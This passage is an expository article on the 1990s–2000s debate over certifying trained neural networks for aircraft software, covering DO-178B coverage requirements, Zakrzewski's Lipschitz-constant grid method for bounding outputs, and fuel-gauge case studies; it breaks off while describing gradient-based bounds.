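# Verification and validation of neural networks: the early case for certifying learned systems

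## What software certification asks for and how a neural network differs

Verification and validation of a neural network means checking that it meets its stated requirements and serves its intended use. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer sets by fitting the function to example data. Engineers developed this kind of checking in the 1990s, mostly for aircraft and ships, where a software fault can kill people and an outside body has to accept the software before anyone relies on it.

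Engineers thought a neural network could replace a look-up table, which is software that stores a function's values at grid points and interpolates between them. They also thought it could help a flight computer adjust to a stuck rudder or a broken elevator. But the rules for accepting software were developed for programs that people write line by line, whereas training sets a network's weights. The early literature is largely a debate over how far those rules still apply.

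### Verification and validation

Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) give the usual definitions in their NASA report, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*: verification means building the product right, and validation means building the right product. Verification therefore needs a specification, an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. Validation also checks whether the specification, and the product that meets it, suit the job.

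Mackall and colleagues' sample specification for a network on an F-15 research aircraft shows how verification differs from validation. The network supplies stability derivatives, which describe how the forces on the aircraft respond to its motion and controls. The largest error must stay below roughly 15% of an output's range, and the root-mean-square error below roughly 5%. Engineers verify that the network meets these limits by comparing its outputs with reference values. Validation means determining whether the aircraft flies safely with errors of that size, which only simulation and test pilots can do. The two categories overlap in practice. Mackall and colleagues classify stress and timing tests as validation but note that the aerospace industry also counts them as verification.

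"Validation" has a separate meaning in machine learning. Developers often hold back part of their data as a "validation set", which they use to compare candidate networks or to decide when to stop training. Good results on this set don't show whether the specification was right. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996) uses the engineering sense in its title but also has a section on "training, validation and testing" sets, so the confusion dates back to at least 1996.

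### What DO-178B required

Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In civil aviation, the regulator certifies a whole aircraft or engine, never the software alone (Rushby, 2011, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*). Safety engineers work out what would happen if each function failed, and the severity of that failure determines the level assigned to its software. The levels range from A, for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety.

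Guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts the tolerable rate of a catastrophic failure at about one in a billion flight hours. Rushby reconstructs this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which adds up to about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures, then each of those hundred failures must occur less than once in a billion hours for none to be expected in the life of the fleet. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate such a rate before certification by running the system and counting failures.

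The industry responded by demanding evidence of correctness instead. DO-178B, a guideline from RTCA, an American association of aeronautical organisations, was the main statement of that demand from 1992 until its successor, DO-178C, appeared in 2012. It sets out 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D. The FAA accepted it as one means of gaining approval and allowed others.

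Most of the objectives concern the steps that lead from requirements to code to tests. Developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. They trace each piece of code back to a requirement and each requirement forward to a test. Reviewers inspect the documents and the code, and at the higher levels some of this review is independent of the development team. Testers derive test cases from the requirements and include both normal and abnormal inputs.

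The last link is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code those tests exercise. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that DO-178B includes it because tests based on requirements can show that the intended functions work, but not that the code does nothing else. Code that these tests don't reach may implement an unintended function.

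Levels A to C require that every statement run at least once. Levels A and B also require that every decision come out both true and false. Level A alone adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "x or y", one test with x true and y false and another with both false produce both outcomes, but they would also pass if the programmer had forgotten y. A third test, with x false and y true, exposes the mistake. MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. For 36 conditions, the minimum is 37 tests, while testing every combination needs about 69 billion and would take some 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

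Rushby finds no explicit argument in DO-178B connecting the tolerable failure rates, which are frequencies, to the objectives, which concern correctness. The standard also does not state the intent behind most of its objectives. This matters for any new technique because an applicant who proposes an alternative method must show that it satisfies that intent.

### The network as a formula

A network with one layer of hidden neurons computes

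f(x) = W_o g(W_h x + b_h) + b_o

Here x is the list of inputs. The matrix W_h holds the weights that each hidden neuron applies to them, and b_h holds the offset added to each neuron's weighted sum. The fixed nonlinear function g transforms each result, and the weights W_o and offsets b_o combine the transformed values into the output. In the NASA network, g is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

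Two inputs and two hidden neurons are enough to work through by hand. With invented weights and the inputs 0.6 and 0.2:

- Hidden neuron 1: 1.0 × 0.6 + 2.0 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.5, and tanh(0.5) ≈ 0.462.
- Hidden neuron 2: −0.5 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.2, and tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.197.
- Output: 2 × 0.462 − 1 × 0.197 + 0.1 ≈ 0.827.

The program uses only multiplication, addition and one standard curve, with nine constants. A programmer can write it in a few lines and easily trace those lines to the formula.

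This calculation contains no decisions, which makes coverage too easy to achieve. A single test executes every statement, and MC/DC has nothing left to measure. Rushby observes that in conventional code, MC/DC also forces the requirements to be nearly as detailed as the code, because testers must reach every branch with tests drawn from the requirements. It does not force this for a network. The network's behaviour at different speeds and altitudes depends on the weights, so one test can give full coverage and leave the output at every other input unexamined. Tracing also fails, since no requirement explains why a weight is 1.5 and not 1.4. Paven, too, lists the lack of a rigorous specification of what the network does among the reasons why the usual assessment methods no longer cover every aspect of safety.

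The literature calls a network a "black box" for this reason. The more exact term is opacity, meaning the difficulty of telling from a network's weights what it does and why. Anyone can print the nine constants above, but few people could tell from them where the output peaks.

A real installation does have some branches, mostly in the code around the network. In the F-15 specification, the software replaces any Mach number below 0.2 with 0.2 and any above 1.6 with 1.6, and limits altitude to between 5,000 and 50,000 feet. Limits like these help define the input domain, the set of inputs for which engineers claim a guarantee. They keep out-of-range values from reaching the network, but they do not make its output correct for an aircraft actually flying at Mach 1.8.

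### Testing and formal verification

A test shows what a program does for one input. Two inputs stored as 32-bit numbers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than half a million years. Testers must therefore generalise from a sample, but Hayhurst and colleagues warn that the statistical methods that work well for physical devices do not carry over to software.

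Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. The proof for the small network above is short. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the two hidden neurons contribute at most 2 + 1 = 3 in either direction, so the output always lies between −2.9 and 3.1. If the specification is "the output never exceeds 3.5", this bound proves that the network meets it for all inputs, without testing.

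The same argument cannot prove a tighter specification, such as that the output stays below 2 whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. This specification is true, since the maximum output for those inputs is about 1.55, but the argument ignores where the inputs lie and gives a bound of only 3.1. A verifier, meaning any procedure that tries to produce such proofs, is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question of the kind it accepts. The argument from the limits of tanh is sound but incomplete.

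One way to do better is to bound how fast the output can change. A Lipschitz constant is a number K such that a function's output changes by at most K times the change in its input. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so in the example a change in the first input alone can change the output by at most 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as much. If that input shifts by 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.025, so a test result at one point also limits what the output can be at nearby points.

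### Training and operation

During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, usually measured as the mean squared error over all examples. Mackall and colleagues caution that a low mean does not show that the network is adequately trained over the whole range of conditions. For example, if 999 outputs are off by 0.01 and one is off by 1, the root-mean-square error is only about 0.033. The F-15 specification guards against this by limiting the largest error as well as the average.

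After training, engineers test the network on points it has not seen. For one coefficient at Mach 0.2, the NASA training data include sideslip angles of 2 and 5 degrees, and the test data include 3.5 degrees. The correct value at 3.5 degrees is 0.00065, the average of the values at 2 and 5 degrees, which is what linear interpolation in a look-up table would give. Such a test detects wild swings in the network's output between training points, but it cannot reveal a feature of the real aircraft that is missing from the original table.

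Certification depends heavily on whether a network's weights change during operation. Developers fix a pre-trained network's weights before use, while an online-learning network keeps changing its weights as the system operates. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used both kinds. Its pre-trained network held the model of the undamaged aircraft, and its online-learning network was meant to adapt to changes in flight.

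Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, conclude that engineers can analyse a network with fixed weights before use because it is deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, whereas a network that keeps learning needs checks at run time. Many people nonetheless described networks in general as non-deterministic, which confuses training with the behaviour of the trained network. Training often starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks, but each one is deterministic once its weights stop changing.

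### Who took up the question

Aerospace engineers were interested in neural networks before there was a settled way to check them. In October 1991 AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group, held lectures in the United States, Norway and Germany, which it published as *Artificial Neural Network Approaches in Guidance and Control* (1991). By the summer of 1992, researchers on the Usenet discussion network were disputing whether a network could be called fully reliable unless its entire input set had been checked. Armstrong (1992), at the University of Alberta, took up this doubt in a thread on the correctness of neural networks. Peterson (1993) argued in general terms that engineers can verify and validate a trained network much as they do ordinary software.

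Lloyd's Register had certified ships since 1760 and by the 1990s also assessed safety-related software. It commissioned the project for which Paven wrote a thesis at Aston University, and the thesis describes the company's commercial motives. Assessing neural networks was a potential new market, and being first would give the company an advantage over competitors. There was also a risk, because the company could be liable if a system it had certified failed under the certified conditions. Paven drafted guidelines for assessors and tried them on two case studies. A year later, in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, Fischer (1997) examined how noisy the training data are and whether they represent the task. Fischer also examined how to build a network's safety case, which is a documented argument from evidence that a system is safe for its use.

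NASA's reasons had more to do with flying aircraft. The 1997 report *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation* was meant to bring artificial intelligence into traditional software development, partly to keep the American aerospace industry competitive. It included a verification and validation approach for a neural flight controller. The 2002 report by Mackall and colleagues adapted NASA's software procedures to the Intelligent Flight Control System. It concentrated on pre-trained networks and left most of the online-learning problem to research then under way.

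Little had been settled when Taylor, Darrah and Moats surveyed research in progress in *Verification and validation of neural networks* (2003). They accepted that testing on data similar to the training data was adequate for most networks, but judged it insufficient for complex safety-critical and mission-critical systems. Several experimental approaches were emerging, none of them dominant, and they assessed how well each would fit with traditional verification and validation. Kurd and Kelly wrote in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that analytical certification methods were completely absent and that networks in safety-critical work typically had only an advisory role.

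The methods under development in those years fall into a few families:

- Guaranteed bounds on the output for all possible inputs, which *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* derives from Lipschitz constants for networks that replace look-up tables.
- Extraction of readable rules from a trained network, which Darrah, Taylor and Skias, in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, tried on a type of network from adaptive flight control.
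- Stability proofs, which Mackall and colleagues wanted for any algorithm that adapts in flight.
- Adapted development procedures, such as those in the NASA report and the Lloyd's Register guidelines.

NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility contracted the Institute for Scientific Research, where Taylor and Darrah worked, to turn this material into something a project could use. *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2006) introduced the more promising techniques when, according to the publisher's description, no standard for the task existed. Pullum, Taylor and Darrah (2007) then wrote a practical guide, *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks*, intended for use within the existing IEEE standard for verifying and validating software of any kind.

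## The argument that a trained network is ordinary software

Peterson made a general case for treating trained networks like ordinary software. Radoslaw Zakrzewski made a narrower claim and argued for it more exactly in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent filed in December 1999. He worked on aircraft fuel gauging at Simmonds Precision Products in Vermont and wanted to show that certifying a trained network need not be harder than certifying a look-up table.

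The claim covers only feedforward networks with fixed weights. In a feedforward network, signals run from the inputs to the output without looping back, so the output depends only on the current input. Zakrzewski left out online-learning networks, which he conceded may become unstable.

His argument comes down to five premises:

1. Training may be unpredictable, but it ends before anyone uses the network.
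2. Once the weights are fixed, the network is a deterministic function.
3. That function consists of elementary operations.
4. Look-up tables that do the same job are certifiable.
5. If engineers can show that the network stays close to such a table over the whole input domain, the network is as certifiable as the table.

The last two premises directly support the conclusion. The others are needed because nobody could compare a table with a function that changed between tests.

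### Leaving training out of the evidence

Zakrzewski blamed neural networks' reputation for unpredictability on people confusing training with operation. An engineer can examine a finished network without knowing how it was trained, much as a reviewer can test a sorting program without knowing how its author came up with it. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) names overtraining as a fault that this examination has to catch. An overtrained network matches its training examples closely but behaves badly between them.

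The premise holds, but it means every trained network needs its own proof. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) trained networks of several sizes on the same data to suggest movements for a car on a highway. They calculated the highest leftward speed each network could suggest when another vehicle was on the left. The results ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second, and not every network met the safety requirement. A proof about one network therefore does not apply to another, even when both learned from the same data, and engineers who retrain a network have to start the proof again.

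Someone also has to check that the weights are fixed in the installed software. Mackall and colleagues tell engineers to verify that loading a trained network into a new system does not alter its weights.

### Determinism and predictability

The output of a deterministic function can be impossible to foresee without computing it. A cryptographic hash function, for example, turns a file into a short string of digits by a fixed procedure. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can tell what it will be without running the procedure. Zakrzewski writes that a static network's output "can be fully predicted" from its current inputs. This is equally true of a hash function, because anyone can predict its output by computing it.

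Engineers need some idea of how a system will behave on inputs they have not tested. After testing a fuel gauge with 500 kg and 510 kg in the tank, they want to know roughly what it will show at 505 kg. A Lipschitz constant helps with this because it limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Determinism doesn't help, since a hash function is deterministic and has no useful limit of this kind.

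The premise about determinism is true, but the argument also depends on the Lipschitz constant being reasonably small. With a constant of a million, the network's output could vary almost arbitrarily between two test points. Zakrzewski's method calculates such constants from the weights, so the gap is more in his informal argument than in his procedure.

The premise about elementary operations has a similar gap, because every program, including a hash function, consists of them. Zakrzewski infers from the network's simple formula that certifying it should be no more difficult than certifying other software built from elementary functions. This works for the code, since a reviewer can check that a program multiplies, adds and evaluates tanh correctly, but not for the function the code computes with a particular set of weights, because simple steps can combine into complicated behaviour.

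Mackall and colleagues overstate the difference between neural networks and ordinary software when they write that networks "do not execute a set of predefined instructions". A network running on a flight computer executes a fixed sequence of instructions like any other program. But two networks of the same shape can run the same instructions and behave differently because their weights differ.

### What a look-up table offers a reviewer

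Zakrzewski assumes that look-up tables can be certified. He calls certifying them a well-understood problem and describes the approach as accepted within the industry. Whether a network deserves the same treatment depends on what makes a table acceptable.

One advantage of a lookup table is that each entry has its own meaning. An entry might give the mass of fuel in a tank as 412 kg for a certain height and tilt of the fuel surface, and a reviewer can check that figure against the tank's geometry. The entries also bound the values between them, because interpolation takes a weighted average of the entries at the corners of a cell. If the corners hold 400, 404, 410 and 416 kg, every value inside the cell lies between 400 and 416 kg.

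Zakrzewski thinks the only substantial difference between the two kinds of software is that engineers can read the bounds on a table's output from its entries but cannot read a network's bounds directly from its weights. He also says that the interpolated value steadily rises or steadily falls along any straight line within a cell, but this is true only of lines parallel to the axes. For example, if the corners hold 0, 1, 0 and 1 in order around the cell, the values along the diagonal between the two zeros rise to 0.5 and then fall back to 0. This error does not affect his argument, which needs only the bounds.

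But he overlooks other differences. A reviewer can judge a table entry by itself, but not a weight. A wrong entry in a two-input table affects at most the four cells that meet at that point, while a wrong weight can shift the output across the whole domain.

These advantages shrink as tables grow. With 20 points along each axis, a table with three inputs has 8,000 entries and one with five inputs has 3.2 million. Nobody can review that many entries by eye, so engineers would need another program to check them. By Zakrzewski's count, a network with one hidden layer, n inputs and p hidden neurons stores np + 2p + 1 numbers. A network with five inputs and 20 hidden neurons would store 141, though whether 20 neurons are enough depends on the function.

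Structural coverage gives tables no advantage over networks either. The interpolation code is the same whatever numbers the table holds, so tests can cover all of it without checking most of the entries. The same is true of a network's code and its weights. Regulators who accept tables despite this gap can't consistently reject networks because of it alone.

### Replacing a table with a network

In the first of the patent's two cases, a network f replaces a table φ that gives the quantity of fuel in a tank. The inputs are three coefficients that describe the plane of the fuel's surface. Both functions accept inputs from the same rectangular domain, which has a lower and an upper limit for each input. Software for a look-up table usually moves an input that falls outside the limits to a nearby point inside them. Zakrzewski applies the same rule to the network, so neither function receives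 an input from outside the domain.

Engineers then look for bounds on the network's output and on the difference f(x) − φ(x). They compare the two functions at a grid of points and bound how far apart the functions can be between those points. If the difference is small enough everywhere, Zakrzewski judges the network equivalent to the table.

The method doesn't set how narrow the bounds must be. Under the patent's claims, a network counts as verified once engineers can determine the bounds, however wide they are. Taken literally, the claims would pass almost any network, since tanh neurons always give a bounded output. A specification has to supply the tolerance, as the F-15 specification did.

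The network also inherits the table's errors. If the table is within 5 kg of the true quantity and the network is within 3 kg of the table, the network is only guaranteed to be within 8 kg of the true quantity. It is therefore as certifiable as the table only if the requirements allow the extra 3 kg of error.

Two functions with similar values can also have very different slopes. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a function never changes its value by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. A fuel gauge could probably tolerate this ripple, but a flight controller that relies on the slope might respond violently. Zakrzewski's calculation uses the slopes of both functions, but the resulting guarantee covers only their values.

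The most restrictive condition is that engineers must already have a reference function they trust. Zakrzewski assumes that they can calculate φ(x) for any input in the domain and that its values are already certified. The reference does not have to fit on the aircraft, because engineers could run it on the ground. In his 2001 paper, he describes the network as a stand-in for a mapping that is difficult to implement. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, replaced the grid with random samples but still assumed that engineers could calculate the reference value for any input, even if doing so took a lot of computation.

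Image recognition has no such reference function. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades. People can label the pictures they have collected, but no table or formula gives the right answer for all the others. The equivalence argument applies to networks that compress or speed up a calculation people already trust, but not to tasks that people give to a network because nobody knows how to write down a rule for the answer.

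### Estimating fuel from noisy sensors

In the patent's second case, a network estimates the mass of fuel in a tank from sensor readings, which may include pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of ultrasonic pulses. This case has no ready-made table of right answers. The readings are noisy, so slightly different quantities of fuel can produce the same readings, and the best estimate for each set is difficult to calculate.

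The sensor readings also depend on one another. In level flight, two pressure sensors at the same height can't indicate a full tank and an empty one at once, so a rectangular domain of readings would include combinations that never occur.

Zakrzewski therefore starts from the physical state of the tank. In his example, the state x consists of two attitude angles, the height of the fuel surface, the fuel temperature and the magnitude of the acceleration. These five quantities can vary independently, so a rectangular domain suits them. A computer simulation calculates two things from each state: the true fuel quantity φ(x) and the noise-free sensor readings ψ(x). The network receives those readings plus noise ζ, and its error splits into two parts:

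f(ψ(x) + ζ) − φ(x) = [f(ψ(x)) − φ(x)] + [f(ψ(x) + ζ) − f(ψ(x))]

The first bracket is the error without noise. It compares two functions of the state over a rectangular domain, so engineers can bound it as they do when a network replaces a table. The second bracket is the effect of the noise, which is at most K times the largest possible noise, where K is the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the noise-free error is at most 6 kg, K is 4 kg per unit of noise, and the noise never exceeds 0.5 units. The total error is then at most 6 + 4 × 0.5 = 8 kg. A finer grid can tighten the bound on the noise-free error, but it can't reduce the 2 kg that the noise contributes.

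The guarantee holds only relative to the simulation. Suppose the simulation places a pressure sensor 2 cm lower than it really is. Engineers train the network on the simulated readings and then compare it with the same simulation, so the error looks small. The sensor in the real tank gives different readings, so the fuel estimate may be wrong. Zakrzewski acknowledges that an inaccurate simulation produces an inaccurate network. He adds that certifying the network may also require certifying the simulation and the physical sensors.

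He also suggests widening the noise limits to cover any mismatch between simulated and actual readings. This loosens the guarantee, and engineers still need evidence from real tanks to show how large the mismatch can be. Wider limits also correct only for errors in ψ. If the simulation has the wrong tank volume, φ is wrong, and allowing for more sensor noise won't fix it. The calculation verifies the network against the simulation, and validation is still needed to check the simulation against the aircraft.

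Moving fuel causes a further problem. According to the related patent *Liquid gauging apparatus using a time delay neural network*, sensor readings at a single moment do not uniquely determine the state of the tank during transients, such as attitude changes caused by acceleration. If two different quantities of fuel can give the same readings, no function of the current readings alone can be right for both.

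A time-delay network also receives earlier readings, which can help tell such cases apart. But each additional reading adds an input, and by 2004 Zakrzewski accepted that the grid method suited only problems with very few inputs. He thought it practical for time-delay networks only when they used very few delays on a few signals.

In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022), Sidrane, Katz and colleagues returned to the fuel gauge with newer proof methods. Zakrzewski had coded both parts of the simulation as look-up tables, so his guarantee held only relative to interpolated values. Sidrane and colleagues instead worked with the nonlinear sensor equations, enclosing them between upper and lower limits that a solver could handle. They still took the tank's shape from tables based on a computer-aided design model and treated those tables as ground truth, so their guarantee also depended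 on a model.

Sidrane and colleagues trained their own network on simulated readings from nine pressure sensors and on acceleration in three directions. The proof gave a worst-case error of about 15%, and in most parts of the domain the largest error was between 5% and 10%. Random testing with 63,000 samples for each range of fuel mass found much smaller errors than these bounds. But when they fed the worst points from the proof back into the original equations, the errors came close to the bounds, so random testing had missed real failures. They suggested that the network might need retraining.

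They also treated noise differently from Zakrzewski, who assumed fixed limits that the noise never exceeds. They modelled it with bell curves, which have no such limits, and cut off each of the twelve noise sources at three standard deviations. The guarantee therefore covers about 97% of cases under their noise model.

### What the opponents disputed

Taylor and colleagues held that neural networks "do not fit into the current paradigms of software development and certification". They pointed out that neural networks are not programmed line by line, that the result of adaptation is often non-deterministic, and that a network's response may not be predictable. Kurd and Kelly similarly held that a neural network's behaviour, unlike that of ordinary software, is not fully described and open to analysis.

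The two sides still agreed on a good deal. Zakrzewski excluded networks that learn during operation, and Kurd and Kelly suggested that restrictions such as a ban on learning after deployment could make a safety argument possible. They required a network's observable behaviour to be "predictable and repeatable", and fixed weights make it repeatable. They also required that the network produce no hazardous outputs, and suggested output bounds, which Zakrzewski's method supplies, as one possible solution.

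Kurd and Kelly's claim that analytical certification methods were completely absent was also too strong. Zakrzewski had presented such a method in 2001, although only for a narrow class of networks. In 2002, *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* extended the approach to networks built from polynomials and described a software tool that the FAA was then qualifying. Qualification determines whether engineers may rely on a tool's results as evidence, but it does not certify the networks they check with it.

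One disagreement was over what an adequate analysis has to contain. Kurd and Kelly wanted evidence that the network represents the intended function. They argued that studying its outputs for various inputs would not be enough, and wanted an account of how the weights produce the behaviour. Zakrzewski's proof uses the weights to bound how fast the output can change, but it doesn't explain what any individual weight does.

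Zakrzewski has the better case when a trusted table exists. If the network's output is within 3 kg of the table for every admissible input, explaining the weights would not strengthen that guarantee. Kurd and Kelly's demand is more persuasive when there is no table, because engineers can then check the outputs against known answers only at sample points.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the evidence should cover training. Zakrzewski thought engineers could analyse the finished network without considering how it was trained. Mackall and colleagues agreed that fixed weights make a network easier to verify, because engineers can compute the expected output within an acceptable margin of error. But they also wanted checks on the learning algorithm, the training data and the rule for stopping training.

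DO-178B fits their position better, because most of its objectives concern the steps from requirements to code. Zakrzewski could reply that the requirements lead to the table and that his proof connects the table to the network. An applicant would still have to persuade the regulator that this connection satisfies the intent of the objectives.

The two sides disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. Taylor and colleagues were concerned with autonomous mission control, adaptive flight controllers and nuclear reactor controllers, whereas Zakrzewski's simplest example was a fuel table with three inputs.

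Cheng and colleagues later combined parts of both positions. They agreed with the critics that requirement tracing and structural coverage work poorly for networks, and they proposed replacing coverage with formal verification of safety properties. Their driving network had 84 inputs and no trusted table to match, so they could not prove equivalence. They tried instead to prove that it obeyed a single safety rule, a limit on leftward speed. Such a proof would not show that the network's other suggestions are sensible.

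## Proving output bounds from a grid of test points

To treat a network like a look-up table, engineers need bounds on its output between test points. Zakrzewski gets them by running the network on a regular grid of inputs and calculating from its weights how much the output can change between grid points. This proves the bounds for every input in the domain from a finite number of runs.

### The procedure

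The method has six steps:

1. Set a lower and an upper limit for each input, which fixes the input domain.
2. Divide each input's range into equal intervals, which cuts the domain into small rectangular cells.
3. Run the network at every corner of every cell and record the outputs.
4. Calculate a Lipschitz constant K for the network from its weights.
5. In each cell, take the mean of the corner outputs. Add a margin to get an upper bound and subtract it to get a lower bound.
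6. Take the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound over all the cells. The output stays within this range everywhere in the domain.

Zakrzewski illustrates this with two inputs, using five grid values for one and four for the other. That gives 20 test points and 12 cells. Neighbouring cells share corners, so a program has to run the network only once at each point.

The margin comes from the Lipschitz constant. Let x be any point in a cell, y_j the output at corner j, and d_j the distance from x to that corner. The output can change by at most K times the distance, so

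y_j − K d_j ≤ f(x) ≤ y_j + K d_j

A cell with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners and therefore 2ⁿ such pairs of limits. Averaging them gives limits around the mean corner output ȳ, with a margin of K times the average distance from x to the corners. This average distance depends on x, but Zakrzewski shows that it is largest when x is itself a corner, and that every corner gives the same value. He calls this value D_max, and the bound for the whole cell becomes

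ȳ − K D_max ≤ f(x) ≤ ȳ + K D_max

With one input and a step of Δ, a corner is at distance 0 from itself and Δ from the other, so D_max is Δ/2. With two inputs and equal steps, the distances are 0, Δ, Δ and √2 Δ, so D_max is about 0.854Δ.

### Two intersecting cones

For one input, the bound can be shown on a graph of the network's output over an interval. Two lines extend to the right from the graph's left endpoint, one with slope K and the other with slope −K. The graph must stay in the wedge between them, which Zakrzewski calls a cone, because the output cannot rise or fall at a rate greater than K. A similar cone opens to the left from the right endpoint.

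The graph must stay inside both cones, so it lies in the parallelogram where they overlap. The two upper lines cross at the top of the parallelogram, at height (y₁ + y₂)/2 + KΔ/2, which is the upper bound from the formula. The bottom of the parallelogram gives the lower bound.

Zakrzewski says that averaging the limits amounts to taking the intersection of the cones. The two methods give the same highest and lowest points for one input, but for more inputs the averaged bound is looser, though still sound. In a square cell with the same output at all four corners, the cones allow the output to rise at most 0.707KΔ above the corner value, at the centre of the cell, while the averaged formula allows 0.854KΔ.

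### Calculating the constant from the weights

Suppose a network has one hidden layer, and neuron k has input weights w_k, offset b_k and output weight a_k. For any two inputs v and z, the outputs differ by

f(v) − f(z) = Σ a_k [g(w_k·v + b_k) − g(w_k·z + b_k)]

The offset b_o has dropped out because it is the same in both outputs. If the slope of g never exceeds s, the square bracket is at most s times the change in the neuron's weighted sum. That change is at most the length of w_k times the distance between v and z, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. (The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, written ‖w_k‖.) Adding up the neurons gives

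K = s Σ |a_k| ‖w_k‖

The value of s is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic function, another common S-shaped curve.

The earlier two-input network had hidden weights (1, 2) and (−0.5, 1.5) and output weights 2 and −1. Its constant is 2 × √5 + 1 × √2.5, or about 6.05, but the steepest slope it can approach is about 4.47. The formula overestimates because it adds the two neurons' maximum effects as if both occurred at the same point and pushed the output in the same direction.

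Zakrzewski also derives constants from the weight matrices as a whole. One version multiplies the length of the output weight vector by the spectral norm of the hidden weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input vector. This gives 5.72 for the same network. But calculating a spectral norm usually requires an iterative numerical routine, and Zakrzewski thought a regulator might want that routine certified too.

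The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, avoids this problem because it needs only elementary arithmetic. It gives 6.12 here, but Zakrzewski estimated that it can be up to √p times the spectral norm for p hidden neurons. In his simulations, the neuron-by-neuron formula usually gave the lowest constant, although it doesn't in this example. He advised calculating every version and using the smallest, since each is a valid limit.

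He confined the derivation to one hidden layer, which he thought was usually enough, and said that the method extends easily to more. Engineers can extend it by multiplying the constants of successive layers, but this also multiplies the overestimates. If the constant for each of ten layers is twice as large as necessary, the product is about a thousand times too large, so the grid has to be about a thousand times finer along every input.

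### A worked example

Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = tanh(2x) − 0.5 tanh(x), for x between 0 and 1

The constant K is at most 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. With a step of 0.1, the margin is 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 on either side of the mean of the two endpoint values.

At 0.8 and 0.9, the network's outputs are 0.5897 and 0.5887. Their mean is 0.5892, so the output between these points lies between about 0.464 and 0.714. That upper bound is the highest for any interval. The lowest lower bound is 0.0738 − 0.125 = −0.051, for the interval between 0 and 0.1, where the outputs at the endpoints are 0 and 0.1475. Eleven runs of the network therefore prove that the output stays between −0.051 and 0.714. The true range is 0 to about 0.590.

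A margin of 0.01 requires a step of 0.008, since half the step is 0.004 and 2.5 × 0.004 = 0.01. The interval from 0 to 1 then has 125 cells and 126 test points, and the proven range narrows to between −0.004 and 0.600. Making the margin 12.5 times smaller takes about 11.5 times as many runs.

Engineers can also improve the bound without adding points. The constant of 2.5 uses the maximum slope of tanh for both neurons, which they reach only near x = 0. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the slope of tanh is at most 0.151 for the first neuron and 0.559 for the second. The constant for this interval is therefore 2 × 0.151 + 0.5 × 0.559 ≈ 0.58, which reduces the margin from 0.125 to 0.029. Zakrzewski recommends such local constants, although a program has to recalculate them for every cell. In this example they lower the overall upper bound to 0.624. The lower bound stays at −0.051 because both neurons are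 steepest at x = 0.

The table compares these results with the range that follows from the limits of tanh alone and with the range from the gradient method described next.

| Method | Test points | Proven lower bound | Proven upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Limits of tanh alone | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| One constant, step 0.1 | 11 | −0.051 | 0.714 |
| Local constants, step 0.1 | 11 | −0.051 | 0.624 |
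| One constant, step 0.008 | 126 | −0.004 | 0.600 |
| Gradients, step 0.1 | 11 | −0.006 | 0.601 |
| True range | – | 0 | 0.590 |

Whether a bound is good enough depends on the specification. If the output must never exceed 0.65, eleven points and a single constant cannot prove it, but 22 points can. If the limit is 0.58, no grid can prove it because the output at the test point 0.8 already exceeds it. A fine enough grid can prove or refute any limit except one exactly equal to the network's true maximum. The method is therefore sound and, apart from that case, complete, provided that engineers can test enough points.

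The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Zakrzewski accepted that certification should address rounding but did not expect it to be a major issue, because most of the calculations are additions, subtractions and multiplications. He was probably right for a margin of 0.01, since an error in the fifteenth digit is tiny by comparison, though a strict proof must still allow for it.

### Tighter bounds from gradients

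The margin K D_max allows for the steepest slope anywhere, even in cells where the network is almost flat. Zakrzewski's tighter version also calculates the gradient (the output's slope with respect to each input) at each corner.

A second constant, K′, limits how fast the gradient can change. For a network with one input, the formula reduces to

K′ = s₂ Σ |a_k| w_k²

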